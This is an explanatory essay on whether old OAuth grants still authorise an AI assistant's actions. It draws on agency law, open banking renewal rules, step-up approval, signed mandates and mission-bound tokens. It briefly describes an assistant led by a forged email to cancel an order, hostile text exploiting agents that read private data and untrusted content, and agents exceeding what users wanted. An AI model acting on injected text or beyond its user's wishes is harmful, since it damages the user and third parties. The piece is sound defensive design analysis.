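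Salesforce received valid tokens for an app that its customers had approved. The tokens did not identify who was using them, and the customers' earlier approval did not show that anyone at those companies wanted the exports in August. The standing grants worked as designed even though the wrong people were using them, and Google stressed that the problem was not a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

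Salesforce's 2026 rules for partner apps would have made the same theft harder. They require an allowlist of at most 256 internet addresses from which an app may refresh its tokens, so Salesforce would reject a stolen refresh token that arrived through Tor. They also require rotation, so a stolen refresh token stops working once the real app uses it. The 30-day inactivity limit would have done little to prevent the theft, because a connection in regular use never reaches it.

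None of this would have stopped Maya's assistant from cancelling the order because of a forged email. In the Drift case, intruders had stolen the tokens. Maya's assistant is the software she approved, and it would refresh its token from the vendor's usual address, so it would pass every check designed to catch a thief. Revoking the tokens and reconnecting the app is a sound response to a theft once the vendor has removed the intruders, but if Maya did the same after the cancellation, she would give the assistant the same access again.

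## Judging whether an old grant covers today's action

Nobody stole the token that Maya's assistant used on 9 September, and the January grant it was issued under was still in force. It is harder to say whether the assistant had permission to cancel the order, because people use "permission" to mean three different things.

- The token may be valid. The mail service can establish this from the signature, the expiry time and the scope.
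- Maya's permission may cover this kind of act. That depends on what she meant to allow, and whether she would still allow it.
- The act may bind her or her company. That is a legal matter, and what the supplier knew can count for as much as what Maya wanted.

Almost any combination of these can hold without the others. In the table, the company would be bound, because Maya places orders for her employer.

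| What happened | Is the token valid? | Does her permission cover it? | Is her company bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya told the assistant in January to cancel orders more than two weeks late, and this one is three weeks late | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant misreads a delivery notice and cancels an order that is on time | Yes | No | Probably |
| The same, but an hour earlier Maya told the supplier by phone that she needed the goods | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
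| Maya disconnects the assistant at 09:10, but its last token still works at 09:14 | Yes | No, she has withdrawn it | Probably, if the supplier had no reason to doubt the email |
| Maya asks for the cancellation at 10:05, but the token has expired and the server refuses a new one | No | Yes | No, because nothing reached the supplier |

A system that checks only the token treats the first four rows alike.

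### What can change after consent

The scopes in Maya's grant were the same in September as in January. Five things around them could have changed.

The task the grant was made for may be over. Suppose Maya connected the assistant to help prepare for a trade fair in March. The fair has ended, but the assistant can still write to exhibitors, suppliers and everyone else.

Maya's role or wishes may have changed. If she moved from purchasing to marketing in June, she lost her authority to cancel orders, and so did the assistant, which had that authority only through her. Or she may have kept her job but lost confidence in the assistant after it sent an awkward reply in May, and complained to a colleague without opening the settings page to revoke its access.

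The data a scope covers can change while the scope stays the same. In January, permission to read Maya's mail gave the agent access to quotations and invoices. In July, she began standing in for the office manager and receiving the monthly payroll files, so the same permission also let the agent read every colleague's salary and bank details.

The vendor can give the agent new tools. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, explains that hostile text becomes dangerous when one agent can read private data, takes in content from strangers, and can send information out. An assistant that could only read a folder of contracts in January had just the first of these. If the vendor added web browsing in May, it acquired the other two without asking for any new permission to the folder. (Maya's assistant had all three from the start, since it could read strangers' emails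 and send its own.)

Finally, the vendor can change the model. The large AI companies each release several new models a year, so an assistant could easily go through two or three in 240 days while its user's approval stays the same. The newer model may well be better on average, but Maya's confidence came from watching the old one, and the two may differ on the kind of email that matters to her. She would expect a staffing agency to tell her if it replaced her human assistant, and she has the same reason to want notice of a new model.

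No single party has all of this information. Maya knows her own wishes, her employer knows her role, and the vendor knows the tools and the model. The authorization server renews the agent's access, but by default it receives none of this information.

### Mission drift

McGuinness calls the task that a user gives an agent its "mission". OAuth issues tokens for individual requests but doesn't tie them to the approved task. Every token can therefore be valid and every request in scope even after the agent has moved on to something the user never approved. The "Mission Drift" section of McGuinness's draft covers a narrower risk, that an agent will keep collecting tokens until it can do more than the task requires.

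Drift in the wider sense can happen without anyone making a bad decision. Suppose Maya's assistant went through these stages:

1. In January it answers exhibitors' questions about the trade fair.
2. In February it chases suppliers whose deliveries for the fair are late.
3. In April, with the fair over, it goes on chasing late deliveries for other orders.
4. In July it begins to agree new delivery dates with suppliers.
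5. In September it cancels an order.

Each stage is a modest extension of the one before, so a reviewer who compared each act with last month's would probably approve all of them. The reviewer needs to compare January with September, because in that time the assistant has gone from answering questions to ending contracts.

McGuinness's *Mission-Bound OAuth* distinguishes between whether a request is permitted now and whether the mission should still be running. The draft would have the authorization server record the approved task and stop issuing tokens when it ends, but the server would not judge individual acts. McGuinness acknowledges this and warns that even an active mission can turn into general-purpose authority for consequential actions. A person or other software therefore still has to decide whether today's action falls within what the user allowed.

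### What an old approval is worth

There is a good case for giving Maya's January click little weight. She approved the access for a purpose that the consent screen gave her no way to express. She could let the assistant send any email or none, so her acceptance of the broad permission is mostly evidence of what the provider offered. It doesn't mean she agreed to every use of that permission, just as a company that gives a cleaner a master key hasn't agreed that the cleaner may read the files in every room.

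The vendor could argue that Maya could have refused or told the assistant its limits, and that software can't follow limits nobody stated. That is fair for acts close to the original purpose, but the same argument would also excuse selling the contents of her inbox.

Her silence since January is weak evidence too. How weak depends on how many people who no longer wanted the assistant to have access would have disconnected it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of users who still want an assistant to have access leave it connected, and that 80% of those who no longer want this also leave it connected because they have forgotten about it. An investigator who thought it 50% likely that Maya still wanted the assistant to have access should raise that only to 53% on learning that she had left it connected. If a reminder had led most of the unwilling users to disconnect, leaving only 20%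 connected, the investigator should raise it to about 82%. Many people in the survey of Google users didn't recall apps that still had access to their accounts, which suggests that without reminders the lower figure may often be closer to the truth.

On the other hand, people give standing instructions so that they don't have to approve every action. A tenant who sets up a monthly rent payment doesn't want the bank to ask every month whether the rent is still due. If Maya's assistant asked her to confirm each meeting and reply, it would save her very little work, and she would soon approve its requests without reading them.

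A grant's age matters only because it gives other things time to change. If Maya's job, wishes, data, tools and model were all the same as on 12 January, her approval would be as good on day 240 as on day 2. Even a grant from yesterday would be stale if her employer had reassigned her overnight. If there were a 5% chance each month of a change that mattered, the chance of at least one in eight months would be about 34%. That is a reason to check an old grant, but not to assume it has lapsed.

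Defenders of old grants can also argue that users are free to revoke them, which is true of Maya, who clicked "approve" herself and could find the setting if she looked. An employee whose administrator approved the app for the whole company is less free to do so, and the option is not much use to anyone who has forgotten that the grant exists.

Separating the acts a user has seen from those they haven't resolves much of the disagreement. Maya's assistant has been moving meetings since January, and every move appears in a calendar she reads daily, so her silence is evidence that she is content with them. But the assistant has never cancelled an order before, so she has had nothing to object to, and her silence is almost no evidence that she would approve of a cancellation.

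### If the assistant were a person

Courts have long had to decide when permission to act for someone ends. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes the US rules on people who act for others. Judges often rely on it, although it isn't a statute. It calls the person who gives authority the principal and the person who acts the agent.

Suppose a human assistant named Daniel had been running Maya's mailbox since 12 January. He has "actual authority" to cancel the order on 9 September if he reasonably believes at that time, based on what Maya has communicated to him, that she wants him to. What she told him in January may be good evidence of what she wants in September, but he can't rely on it if something since then should have changed his mind.

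Daniel's authority can end even if Maya says nothing. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances should reasonably lead him to conclude that she would no longer agree. If he knows that she moved to marketing in June, he should realize that she no longer wants him cancelling purchasing's orders. This supports the argument that consent to one purpose has limits. But those who say that age changes nothing have the stronger argument about elapsed time, because section 3.09 sets no time limit. The passing of 240 days would not by itself end his authority, and neither would Maya's forgetting about the arrangement if Daniel had no way to know that she had.

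Maya can also revoke Daniel's authority at any time, whatever they agreed. The revocation takes effect when he has notice of it. If she told the IT department on Monday and nobody told Daniel until Thursday, he had authority until Thursday.

The supplier is in a different position because it can't see what Maya and Daniel said to each other. It can rely on "apparent authority", which exists when an outsider reasonably believes, based on something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. Ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. If Maya had introduced Daniel to the supplier as the person who handles her orders, and dismissed him on 8 September without telling the supplier, his cancellation the next day could still bind her.

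The September email is an odder case because the supplier thought Maya wrote it and didn't know about the assistant. But Maya is herself an agent, because she deals with suppliers for her company. If she changed jobs in June and nobody told the supplier, it could still reasonably believe that the company had authorized a cancellation sent from her address. Her company might also ask whether she was entitled to delegate the work. Under American Law Institute rules, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and an employee who connects an assistant on her own initiative may have neither.

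Even if an agent acted without authority, a person can be liable to an outsider who justifiably acted on the belief that the transaction was on that person's account. This can happen if the person carelessly caused the belief, or learned of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose the assistant had sent the supplier a mistaken cancellation in August, and Maya noticed but did nothing and left the assistant connected. The supplier would have a much better argument in September.

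### Powers of attorney and the passage of time

The strongest legal support for old permissions comes from powers of attorney, documents in which one person authorizes another to act for them, for example by managing a bank account. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for US states, the authority lasts until something ends it, no matter how long ago the person signed, unless the document says otherwise. According to the official comment, a power of attorney does not become "stale". Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5-502* has a similar rule for durable powers, which remain valid if the signer becomes incapacitated. Unless the document states an end date, the holder can use it "notwithstanding the lapse of time".

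On its own, the rule on lapse of time would mean that Maya's grant was as valid on day 240 as on day 1. One reason for caution is that, under the same Act, a power of attorney ends when its purpose is accomplished. If Maya had signed one for the trade fair, it would have ended with the fair in March, and the rule would not have revived it.

The other reason is that a power of attorney is so different from a consent screen. Someone who signs a power of attorney names a particular person, usually knows that the step is serious, and may sign before a notary. Many people sign one so that it will work years later, when illness has left them unable to renew it. If these documents expired with age, they would stop working when their owners needed them most. None of this applies to the consent screen Maya clicked through in January, and she could have renewed her permission in September if anyone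 had asked.

The common law can treat less formal arrangements differently. According to USLegal, a legal reference site, when the parties haven't set an end date, the agency ends after a reasonable time, which depends partly on the nature of the act. Permission to book a stand at one trade fair would expire sooner than permission to manage someone's diary. This seems a better model for an OAuth grant than the rule for powers of attorney, because it lets permission last longer for some acts within a scope than for others.

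### When the law treats the assistant as a tool

All of this assumed that the assistant was a person. The statutes on electronic contracts instead treat software as something a person uses. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is in force in every US state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe such a program as a tool and make whoever uses it generally responsible for the results.

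Under the Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Either side can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. Electronic agents can also form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Ohio has enacted this rule in *Automated transaction contracts terms*. So "I never saw that email" would be a poor defence on its own for Maya's company. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

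UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, deals with the matter more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one works in steps:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated acts, that procedure governs.
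2. Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide looks for the person with the strongest link to the act, considering who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and trade practice.
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough to defeat attribution.
4. Other law determines the consequences, including liability.

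On this basis, the cancellation would most likely be attributed to Maya's company, which used the assistant for its own purchasing. The vendor controlled the model and the tools, but the order was not the vendor's. The company might still have a claim against the vendor for a defective product, and the Model Law does not affect such a claim.

UNCITRAL uses "attribution" to mean identifying the person behind a system's output, as opposed to the system itself, whereas an investigator uses it to mean finding out whether Maya or the assistant chose to cancel. An act the assistant decided on can still be the company's, so an audit log should name the assistant even if a court wouldn't need it to.

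The Model Law also offers countries an optional rule for unexpected actions. Under this rule, the supplier could not rely on the cancellation if Maya's company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. The guide applies the rule to errors and third-party interference, so it could cover a forged email. But if the forgery fooled only the assistant, and the supplier received an ordinary-looking cancellation, the second condition would not be met and the company would bear the loss. If Maya had told the supplier an hour earlier that she needed the goods, the supplier should at least have called to check.

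Businesses that deal with each other can often agree in advance that, for example, a cancellation above a certain value counts only after a named employee confirms it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for such contracts in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

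### Where the analogy with a human agent fails

Under current US law, Maya's assistant is not an agent in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a computer program cannot be one, even when it serves as an intermediary. Powell likewise reads the Restatement as treating programs as mere instrumentalities of the people who use them. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool fits this view, although that case concerned computer-access laws. Some legal writers want the law to treat software called an "agent" like a human agent, a proposal that Desai (2026) examines at length.

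Treating the assistant as a tool probably weakens Maya's position. If Daniel exceeded his authority and the supplier had no good reason to think he was authorized, agency law would let Maya's company disown what he did. The company can't easily make that argument about the assistant if it is only a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The company would have to rely instead on other rules, such as those on mistake or a rule like UNCITRAL's optional one.

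It is also unclear who must notice that circumstances have changed. Daniel is expected to judge whether Maya would still agree, and his authority ends when he should conclude that she wouldn't. The law puts no such duty on a program. The duty might fall on the vendor, who can't see Maya's new job title, or on Maya, who may not remember the grant. The same problem arises when authority depends on notice. A principal's death, for instance, ends a human agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it, but a scheduled assistant could go on answering a dead user's mail for months because nobody is responsible for notifying it.

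Another gap is loyalty, since Daniel would owe Maya a duty to act for her benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have thought a lot about how agents should work from incomplete instructions, which agency law addresses with the idea of implied authority, but too little about loyalty and the outsiders whom agents deal with. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that a human agency relationship typically joins one principal to one agent, whereas an AI agent also involves a company that trained the model, one that hosts it, and one that built the software around it. Each company can change how the assistant behaves, but none has agreed with Maya to act for her.

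These differences make agency law a poor guide to who pays. It is a better guide to how a well-designed assistant should treat old permission, because a builder can choose to hold software to Daniel's standard. Before acting, the assistant should have good reason to think Maya currently wants the action.

### A test for old permission

That standard is too vague to build or to audit against. Five questions make it more definite:

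- Purpose: does the act serve something the user asked for, or would plainly have expected when giving the permission?
- Change: since the user last showed approval of such acts, has anything relevant changed in the task, the role, the data, the tools or the model?
- Stakes: what is the worst likely result if the user doesn't want this, including for other people?
- Reversibility: who could undo it, at what cost, and would anyone notice in time?
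- Current will: what is the latest sign that the user wants acts of this kind, and had the user seen enough for that sign to mean anything?

An assistant can judge whether an old permission plausibly covers an action by considering the permission's purpose and what has changed since it was granted. The higher the stakes and the harder the action is to reverse, the surer the assistant has to be before it acts without asking. Evidence of what the person wants now can make it sure enough.

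A little arithmetic shows how much the required certainty varies. Let *p* be the probability that Maya wants the act, *c* the cost to her of answering a question about it, and *H* the harm if the assistant does it against her wishes. Acting without asking makes sense only when

(1 − *p*) × *H* < *c*

Suppose a question costs Maya $2 of her time. If wrongly moving a meeting would cost $10 to fix, the assistant should move it without asking only if it is more than 80% sure the grant covers the change. If wrongly cancelling an order would cost $3,000, it should be more than 99.93% sure. These figures are invented, and they ignore that people stop reading prompts when they get too many. But even if that raised the cost of a question to $20, the assistant would still need to be more than 99.3% sure before cancelling the order without asking.

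Vendors have started to build similar distinctions into products. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system from ChainIT that checks authority at the time of the transaction instead of relying on an earlier approval. How strict the checks are depends on factors such as the payment's value, whether it can be reversed and the history with the payee. Because Blackburn, Hines and colleagues are describing their own company's product, the paper shows that companies see a need for such checks but doesn't show that the checks work.

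An investigator can ask the same five questions about a past action, using only what the assistant and its operators could have known at the time. If Maya changed her mind on 8 September and told nobody, the assistant did nothing wrong on the 9th by relying on her earlier instructions.

### Three acts on day 240

Suppose that on 9 September the assistant is about to do three things: move Thursday's call with a supplier from 14:00 to 15:00 at the supplier's request, cancel order 1187 because it looks late, and send the latest payroll files in response to an emailed request that appears to come from a new accountant. The January grant technically covers all three, since it lets the assistant manage the calendar and read and send mail.

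| | Moving the call | Cancelling the order | Forwarding the payroll files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managing her calendar, as she asked | Doubtful, unless she gave a rule about late orders | None that she ever mentioned |
| Change | Nothing that affects calls | Possibly her role or the agreed delivery date | The files began arriving in July |
| Stakes | A few minutes | About $3,000 | Colleagues' salaries and bank details |
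| Reversibility | Easy | Depends on the supplier | Practically none |
| Current will | About 70 similar changes, in plain view | No earlier cancellations | No sign at all |
| Result | Go ahead | Ask, or find a specific instruction | Stop |

The assistant should move the call. It has changed about 70 meetings since January, and Maya has reversed three of them. The reversals support moving the call because they show that she looks at the changes and corrects the ones she dislikes. About 96% of the changes have stood, well above the calculated threshold of 80%. The three reversals are still worth checking for a pattern. If all three were meetings with her manager, the assistant should ask before moving another of those.

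The January grant isn't enough to justify cancelling the order. Past performance could hardly supply the missing certainty, since 99.93% means fewer than one unwanted cancellation in about 1,500. Specific, recent evidence would help. If Maya typed "cancel order 1187" that morning, the assistant can go ahead, using the old grant only to carry out her new decision. If she gave it a rule in January about late orders, the assistant should confirm that she still works in purchasing and that nobody has agreed to a later delivery date. If she did neither, it should ask her.

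The supplier's terms could change that answer. If the supplier reinstated any order within a day for a $20 fee, and Maya reliably read her receipts the same day, the harm from a mistake would fall from $3,000 to about $20, and the required certainty would fall to 90%. A clear rule from January might then be enough for the assistant to cancel without asking. None of this affects whether the cancellation binds the company. If the assistant sends it without good grounds and the supplier has no reason to suspect anything, Maya's company will probably have to accept the cancellation or pay to reverse it.

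The payroll files are the clearest case, because the other people on the list never gave the assistant permission for anything. Even a new, genuine instruction from Maya might not be enough, since she is only standing in for the office manager and may have no right to send the files outside the company. The law on automated contracts would be little help afterwards, because sending the files to a stranger forms no contract. The consequences would depend mainly on privacy and employment law. The assistant should leave the files where they are and pass the request to whoever runs payroll, who can call the accountant on a number that didn't come from the email.

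## Renewing, narrowing and ending standing grants

Maya's January grant allowed the assistant to move a call, cancel an order or forward the payroll files, so the assistant had to judge which of these she would want. A better system would leave less to the assistant's judgement. The grant could expire unless Maya renewed it. The system could also ask her again before certain actions, accept a signed instruction with limits, or tie the grant to a single task. Each design requires some of her attention, and each fails in a different way.

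### Making the permission run out

Open banking, which lets people share their bank data with other companies' apps, is the longest public trial of expiring permission. Someone who connects a budgeting app is in much the same position as Maya, because one approval can let the app read their account for years.

| Rules | What the customer must do | How often | Maya's last decision before 9 September under the same rule |
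|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Sign in to the bank again with strong authentication | Every 180 days | 11 July |
| UK | Tell the app that they still want it to have access | Every 90 days | 11 July, after an earlier one on 12 April |
| Australia | Give a new consent | At least every 12 months, or up to 7 years for some business consents | 12 January |
| US, not in force | Authorize the app again | Every year | 12 January |

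The EU's interval was originally 90 days, and the European Commission doubled it to 180 in an amendment that took effect in July 2023. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority kept the 90 days but changed what customers are asked and who asks them. Since 2022, the app rather than the bank has had to ask customers to confirm their consent, and it must stop collecting data if they don't.

For an old grant, it is better to ask whether the person still wants the app to have access, as the UK does, than to make them sign in again. Signing in again proves only that the right person is at the keyboard. Confirming in the app is also quicker than visiting the sign-in page of every connected bank.

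The US one-year limit is not being enforced, so American companies can choose whether to require yearly renewal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized its data-sharing rule in October 2024, and the largest banks were due to comply by 1 April 2026. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) explains that the date passed without effect because a federal court had barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsiders it. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in August. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) lists the issues under reconsideration, including fees for data access and who may act as a consumer's representative. The one-year limit isn't on that list, but the proposal's contents were not public. The proposal was still under review in October, according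 to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), and the court had not struck down the 2024 rule.

Apps lose customers at renewal, including some who want to stay. The Financial Conduct Authority changed its rule partly because repeated bank sign-ins were a burden and discouraged people from using the services. As an invented example, suppose an app has 1,000 connections and loses 20% at each renewal. After a year, it would have about 410 left with 90-day renewals, 640 with 180-day renewals and 800 with a single yearly renewal.

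A provider choosing a renewal interval should count reconnections as well as lapses, because the number of lapses alone doesn't show whether the rule is working. If 120 of the first 200 people whose grants lapse reconnect within a week, the rule interrupted a service they wanted. The other 80 may have been glad to see it end, or may not have noticed.

An agent can also lose access halfway through a job. If Maya's grant ended overnight, the assistant might be unable to read a supplier's reply to its request for a new delivery date. Narrowing the grant before ending it would be less disruptive. On day 90 the assistant could lose permission to send mail but still be able to read it for another week, while the app reminded Maya to decide whether to renew the grant.

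The main weakness is that renewals are scheduled by date, regardless of whether something important is about to happen. Under the UK's interval, Maya would have renewed in July, 60 days before the cancellation, and a screen showing only the question "Keep this assistant connected?" would have given her no information about orders. A more useful screen would list what the assistant had done since the last renewal, put any new kind of action at the top, and let her withdraw one permission without losing the rest. She might then have noticed in July that the assistant had begun agreeing delivery dates.

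### Asking again before the action

Step-up approval leaves the standing grant in place for routine work and demands a fresh confirmation before chosen actions. If the assistant tried to cancel order 1187 through the supplier's ordering system, it might work like this:

1. The assistant sends the cancellation with its ordinary token.
2. The order service refuses, and replies that this action needs a specific approval.
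3. The assistant asks the authorization server for permission to cancel this one order.
4. The server sends a prompt to Maya's phone, which shows the supplier, the order and what cancelling it would mean.
5. Maya approves with her fingerprint.
6. The server issues a short-lived token that covers only this cancellation, and the assistant tries again.

Step 3 needs something more precise than a scope. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) lets software describe the access it wants as structured data:

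```json
{
  "type": "order_cancellation",
  "locations": ["https://orders.supplier.example"],
  "actions": ["cancel"],
  "identifier": "1187"
}
```

The standard defines the general format, and each service or industry defines its own types. The supplier and the authorization server would first have to agree on what "order_cancellation" means.

For step 4, the OpenID Foundation has a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The assistant starts the request on one machine and Maya answers on another, so no browser redirect is needed and the assistant can't click "approve" itself. The assistant can then check periodically for the answer, or the server can notify it.

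The prompt should take its wording from the structured request, not from the assistant's description of it. Otherwise a forged email could lead the assistant to request a cancellation and describe it as a change of address. The order service must also compare the token with the request it receives, or approval for order 1187 could be used for order 1188. European payment rules similarly tie the customer's authentication to a particular amount and payee.

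Two similar mechanisms are easy to confuse with this one. The *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) lets a service demand a stronger or more recent sign-in. That sign-in shows that Maya was there at 09:10, but not that she agreed to a cancellation. Under an IETF draft, software would be told when its refresh token carries wider permission than its current access token, so that it can request a wider access token when needed. Keeping the everyday access token narrow limits what a thief could do with it. But the assistant can get the wider token without a new authorization process, so Maya isn't asked to decide anything.

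Step-up approval works only if the system can detect consequential actions. The order service can identify a cancellation from the request it receives, but the mail service receives only a request to send a message, even when that message ends a contract. A company could make the assistant cancel orders only through the ordering system, but the supplier would have to ignore cancellations sent by email. Otherwise the company has to ask Maya to approve far more messages or rely on software to read each one and judge its effect.

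People also take time to answer. If Maya is asleep, the assistant has to wait, and the system should treat silence as refusal. The delay is fine for a cancellation that can wait until morning, but it would make the assistant useless for buying tickets that sell out in two minutes.

### How often people say yes

Approval is weak protection if people give it automatically. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve file edits and many commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests.

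Careful users could also produce that figure. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a user who read every one closely would approve 93%. A better test would mix harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them. Still, an approval carries little information on its own, because almost every request gets one.

Experienced users also tend to stop answering requests one at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That makes sense for code that a programmer can inspect and restore, but Maya can't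 step in after the supplier has received her email.

These figures come from one company and cover one product, and most of its users presumably write software. Someone who manages orders might read prompts more carefully, or understand them less well.

Periodic renewals interrupt a person far less than daily approval requests. If Maya had 12 connected services and reconfirmed each every 90 days, she would get about 49 prompts a year (12 × 365 ÷ 90). An agent that asked for 40 approvals a day would produce 14,600. At ten seconds each, those approvals would take her about 40 hours a year, a full working week. At the $2 per question used earlier to weigh asking against acting, the approvals would cost $29,200 a year and the renewals $98.

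A system that asks for approval less often can stop more harmful requests. Suppose the system asks Maya to approve 14,600 requests a year, and one in 500 is harmful, or about 29. If she is so used to approving that she notices only half of the harmful ones, around 15 get through. Now suppose it asks her about only the two most consequential requests each day, or 730 a year, and these include 25 of the 29 harmful ones. If she reads them well enough to stop 90% of those 25, between six and seven of the 29 get through. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the system choosing the right two requests each day.

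Anthropic has tried to reduce prompts in two ways. One is a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the agent can work freely but can't reach other files or unapproved websites. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company reported that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use. The other is a classifier, a model that evaluates actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's article on auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. A sandbox is safer where it fits, because its limits don't depend on interpreting the action. It is little help with Maya's email, because the job requires sending a message to an outside company.

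### Signing the limits in advance

A signed mandate lets a person make a detailed decision once, without having to be present when the agent acts on it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses mandates for purchases. In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user authorized.

When the user is present, they sign a cart mandate, which fixes the exact goods and price. When the user is going to be absent, they sign an intent mandate, which sets the conditions under which the agent may buy. Suppose Maya wants a replacement part that is out of stock:

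1. She tells the assistant to buy one when it returns, from either of two named suppliers, for no more than $400, by 30 September.
2. The assistant turns this into an intent mandate, and Maya checks and signs it on her own device.
3. On 9 September the part comes back into stock at $380. The assistant presents the mandate, and the supplier prepares a cart.
4. The parties check the cart against the mandate. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.
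5. If everything fits, the payment goes through without another question.

For an investigator, this mandate is much better than the January grant because it records that Maya agreed to this kind of purchase, from these suppliers, below this price and before this date. It also limits the loss to $400 if a forged stock notice tricks the assistant, provided that the mandate allows only one purchase and somebody enforces it.

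A signature doesn't make a vague instruction precise. The first version of AP2's intent mandate had separate fields for merchants, products, refundability and an expiry date, and left other conditions to a plain-language description. Two programs might faithfully apply a condition such as "a decent replacement, unless we already have one" and get different results.

Maya also has to predict which conditions will matter. If a colleague finds a spare part in a cupboard on 8 September, the mandate is still valid and the purchase still meets every condition. A signed mandate can become stale like any other grant, but its end date and spending limit reduce the consequences.

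The design also requires the shop, the payment company and the agent's vendor to support the same mandate format, and Maya needs a signing key that the assistant can't use on its own. Payments suit this design because they already have amounts, payees and companies that can refuse them. Order cancellations would need their own format, and Maya's supplier may see little reason to build one.

### Tying every token to one task

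Mission-Bound Authorization, McGuinness's design for tying tokens to an approved task, applies a similar idea to OAuth access in general. Detailed authorization requests can't do this alone, because they describe what an agent may do but not the task, as McGuinness explains in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*. The July 2026 draft calls its record of the task a Mission, and the process has five steps:

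1. **Intent.** The agent's software sends the authorization server a description of the task, the services it needs and an end date. The server treats all of this as an untrusted proposal.
2. **Derived authority.** The server works out which actions at which services the task requires, within its own policy.
3. **Approval.** Maya sees that list of actions and approves it. A screen that shows her only the goal doesn't meet the specification.
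4. **Integrity hashes.** The server computes one hash of the intent and another of the approved authority, and stores both with the Mission.
5. **Gated issuance.** The server issues or refreshes a token only while the Mission is active. Each token carries the Mission's identifier and the hash of the authority.

For the trade fair in March, the intent might read:

```json
{
  "goal": "Chase late deliveries for the March trade fair.",
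  "resources": ["https://mail.example"],
  "constraints": [
    "Write only to supplier.example.",
    "Do not cancel any order."
  ],
  "expires_at": "2026-03-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

From this, the server might derive permission to send mail to addresses at supplier.example. McGuinness defines a standard constraint for this, recipient_domain, which a mail service could check on every message. There is no such constraint for "do not cancel any order". That line would appear on Maya's screen as context, but the mail service could not enforce it.

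The end date would have stopped the September email, because no token may outlast the Mission and the assistant would have lost access at the end of March. The assistant also couldn't have widened the Mission by itself when it moved from late deliveries for the fair to other orders, because wider authority requires a new approval. Maya would have had to decide in April whether she wanted a general supplier assistant.

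The hashes reveal later edits to the stored goal or the approved authority. Using a separate hash for each lets a service that holds the full list of permissions check that list without seeing the task. Neither hash proves that Maya understood the consent screen, or that the screen showed her what the server recorded. An optional companion specification adds a hash of the information prepared for the consent screen, but that hash doesn't capture what her display showed.

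Several of the limits are looser than they look:

- The intent can list signs of success, such as "all deliveries have arrived", but these don't end the Mission. If the last delivery came on 10 March, the assistant would keep its access until the 31st unless somebody revoked it.
- A ceiling on amounts applies to each action separately. An agent with a $500 ceiling could make twenty payments of $499. An experimental companion covers running totals.
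- The server can cap how many times it issues tokens. McGuinness's example uses a cap of 200, which an agent that refreshed every hour would reach in just over eight days.
- A service that reads only ordinary scopes will not enforce the detailed constraints. One that supports Missions must refuse a request if it can't enforce a constraint that applies to it.

McGuinness recommends a separate Mission for each task rather than one broad Mission for an agent's whole life. This keeps each permission meaningful, but an assistant that handles thirty small jobs a month would need thirty approvals. Its vendor would be tempted to ask for a single Mission, "manage Maya's correspondence", lasting until December, which would bring back most of the January grant's problems.

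The draft is a first version by one author, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless someone renews it.

### McGuinness's case against Missions

McGuinness has also made a strong case against the idea in a blog post. The post is about an earlier, larger version of the design, so not all of it applies to the July draft.

One objection is that the design places too much on the authorization server. McGuinness argues that a server whose job was to issue credentials would also have to store approvals, track delegation and decide when work should stop. If it went down, agents would stall. The team that runs it often doesn't know when a trade fair has ended or an employee has changed jobs. An intruder who took over the server could issue tokens and also rewrite the record of what each agent was allowed to do.

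The July draft eases the first of these problems. A service can check a token without calling the authorization server, so an agent can keep working through a short outage until it needs a new token. The draft also moves several functions into optional companions. But the server still holds the approved tasks and controls all further access to them, so it remains an attractive target.

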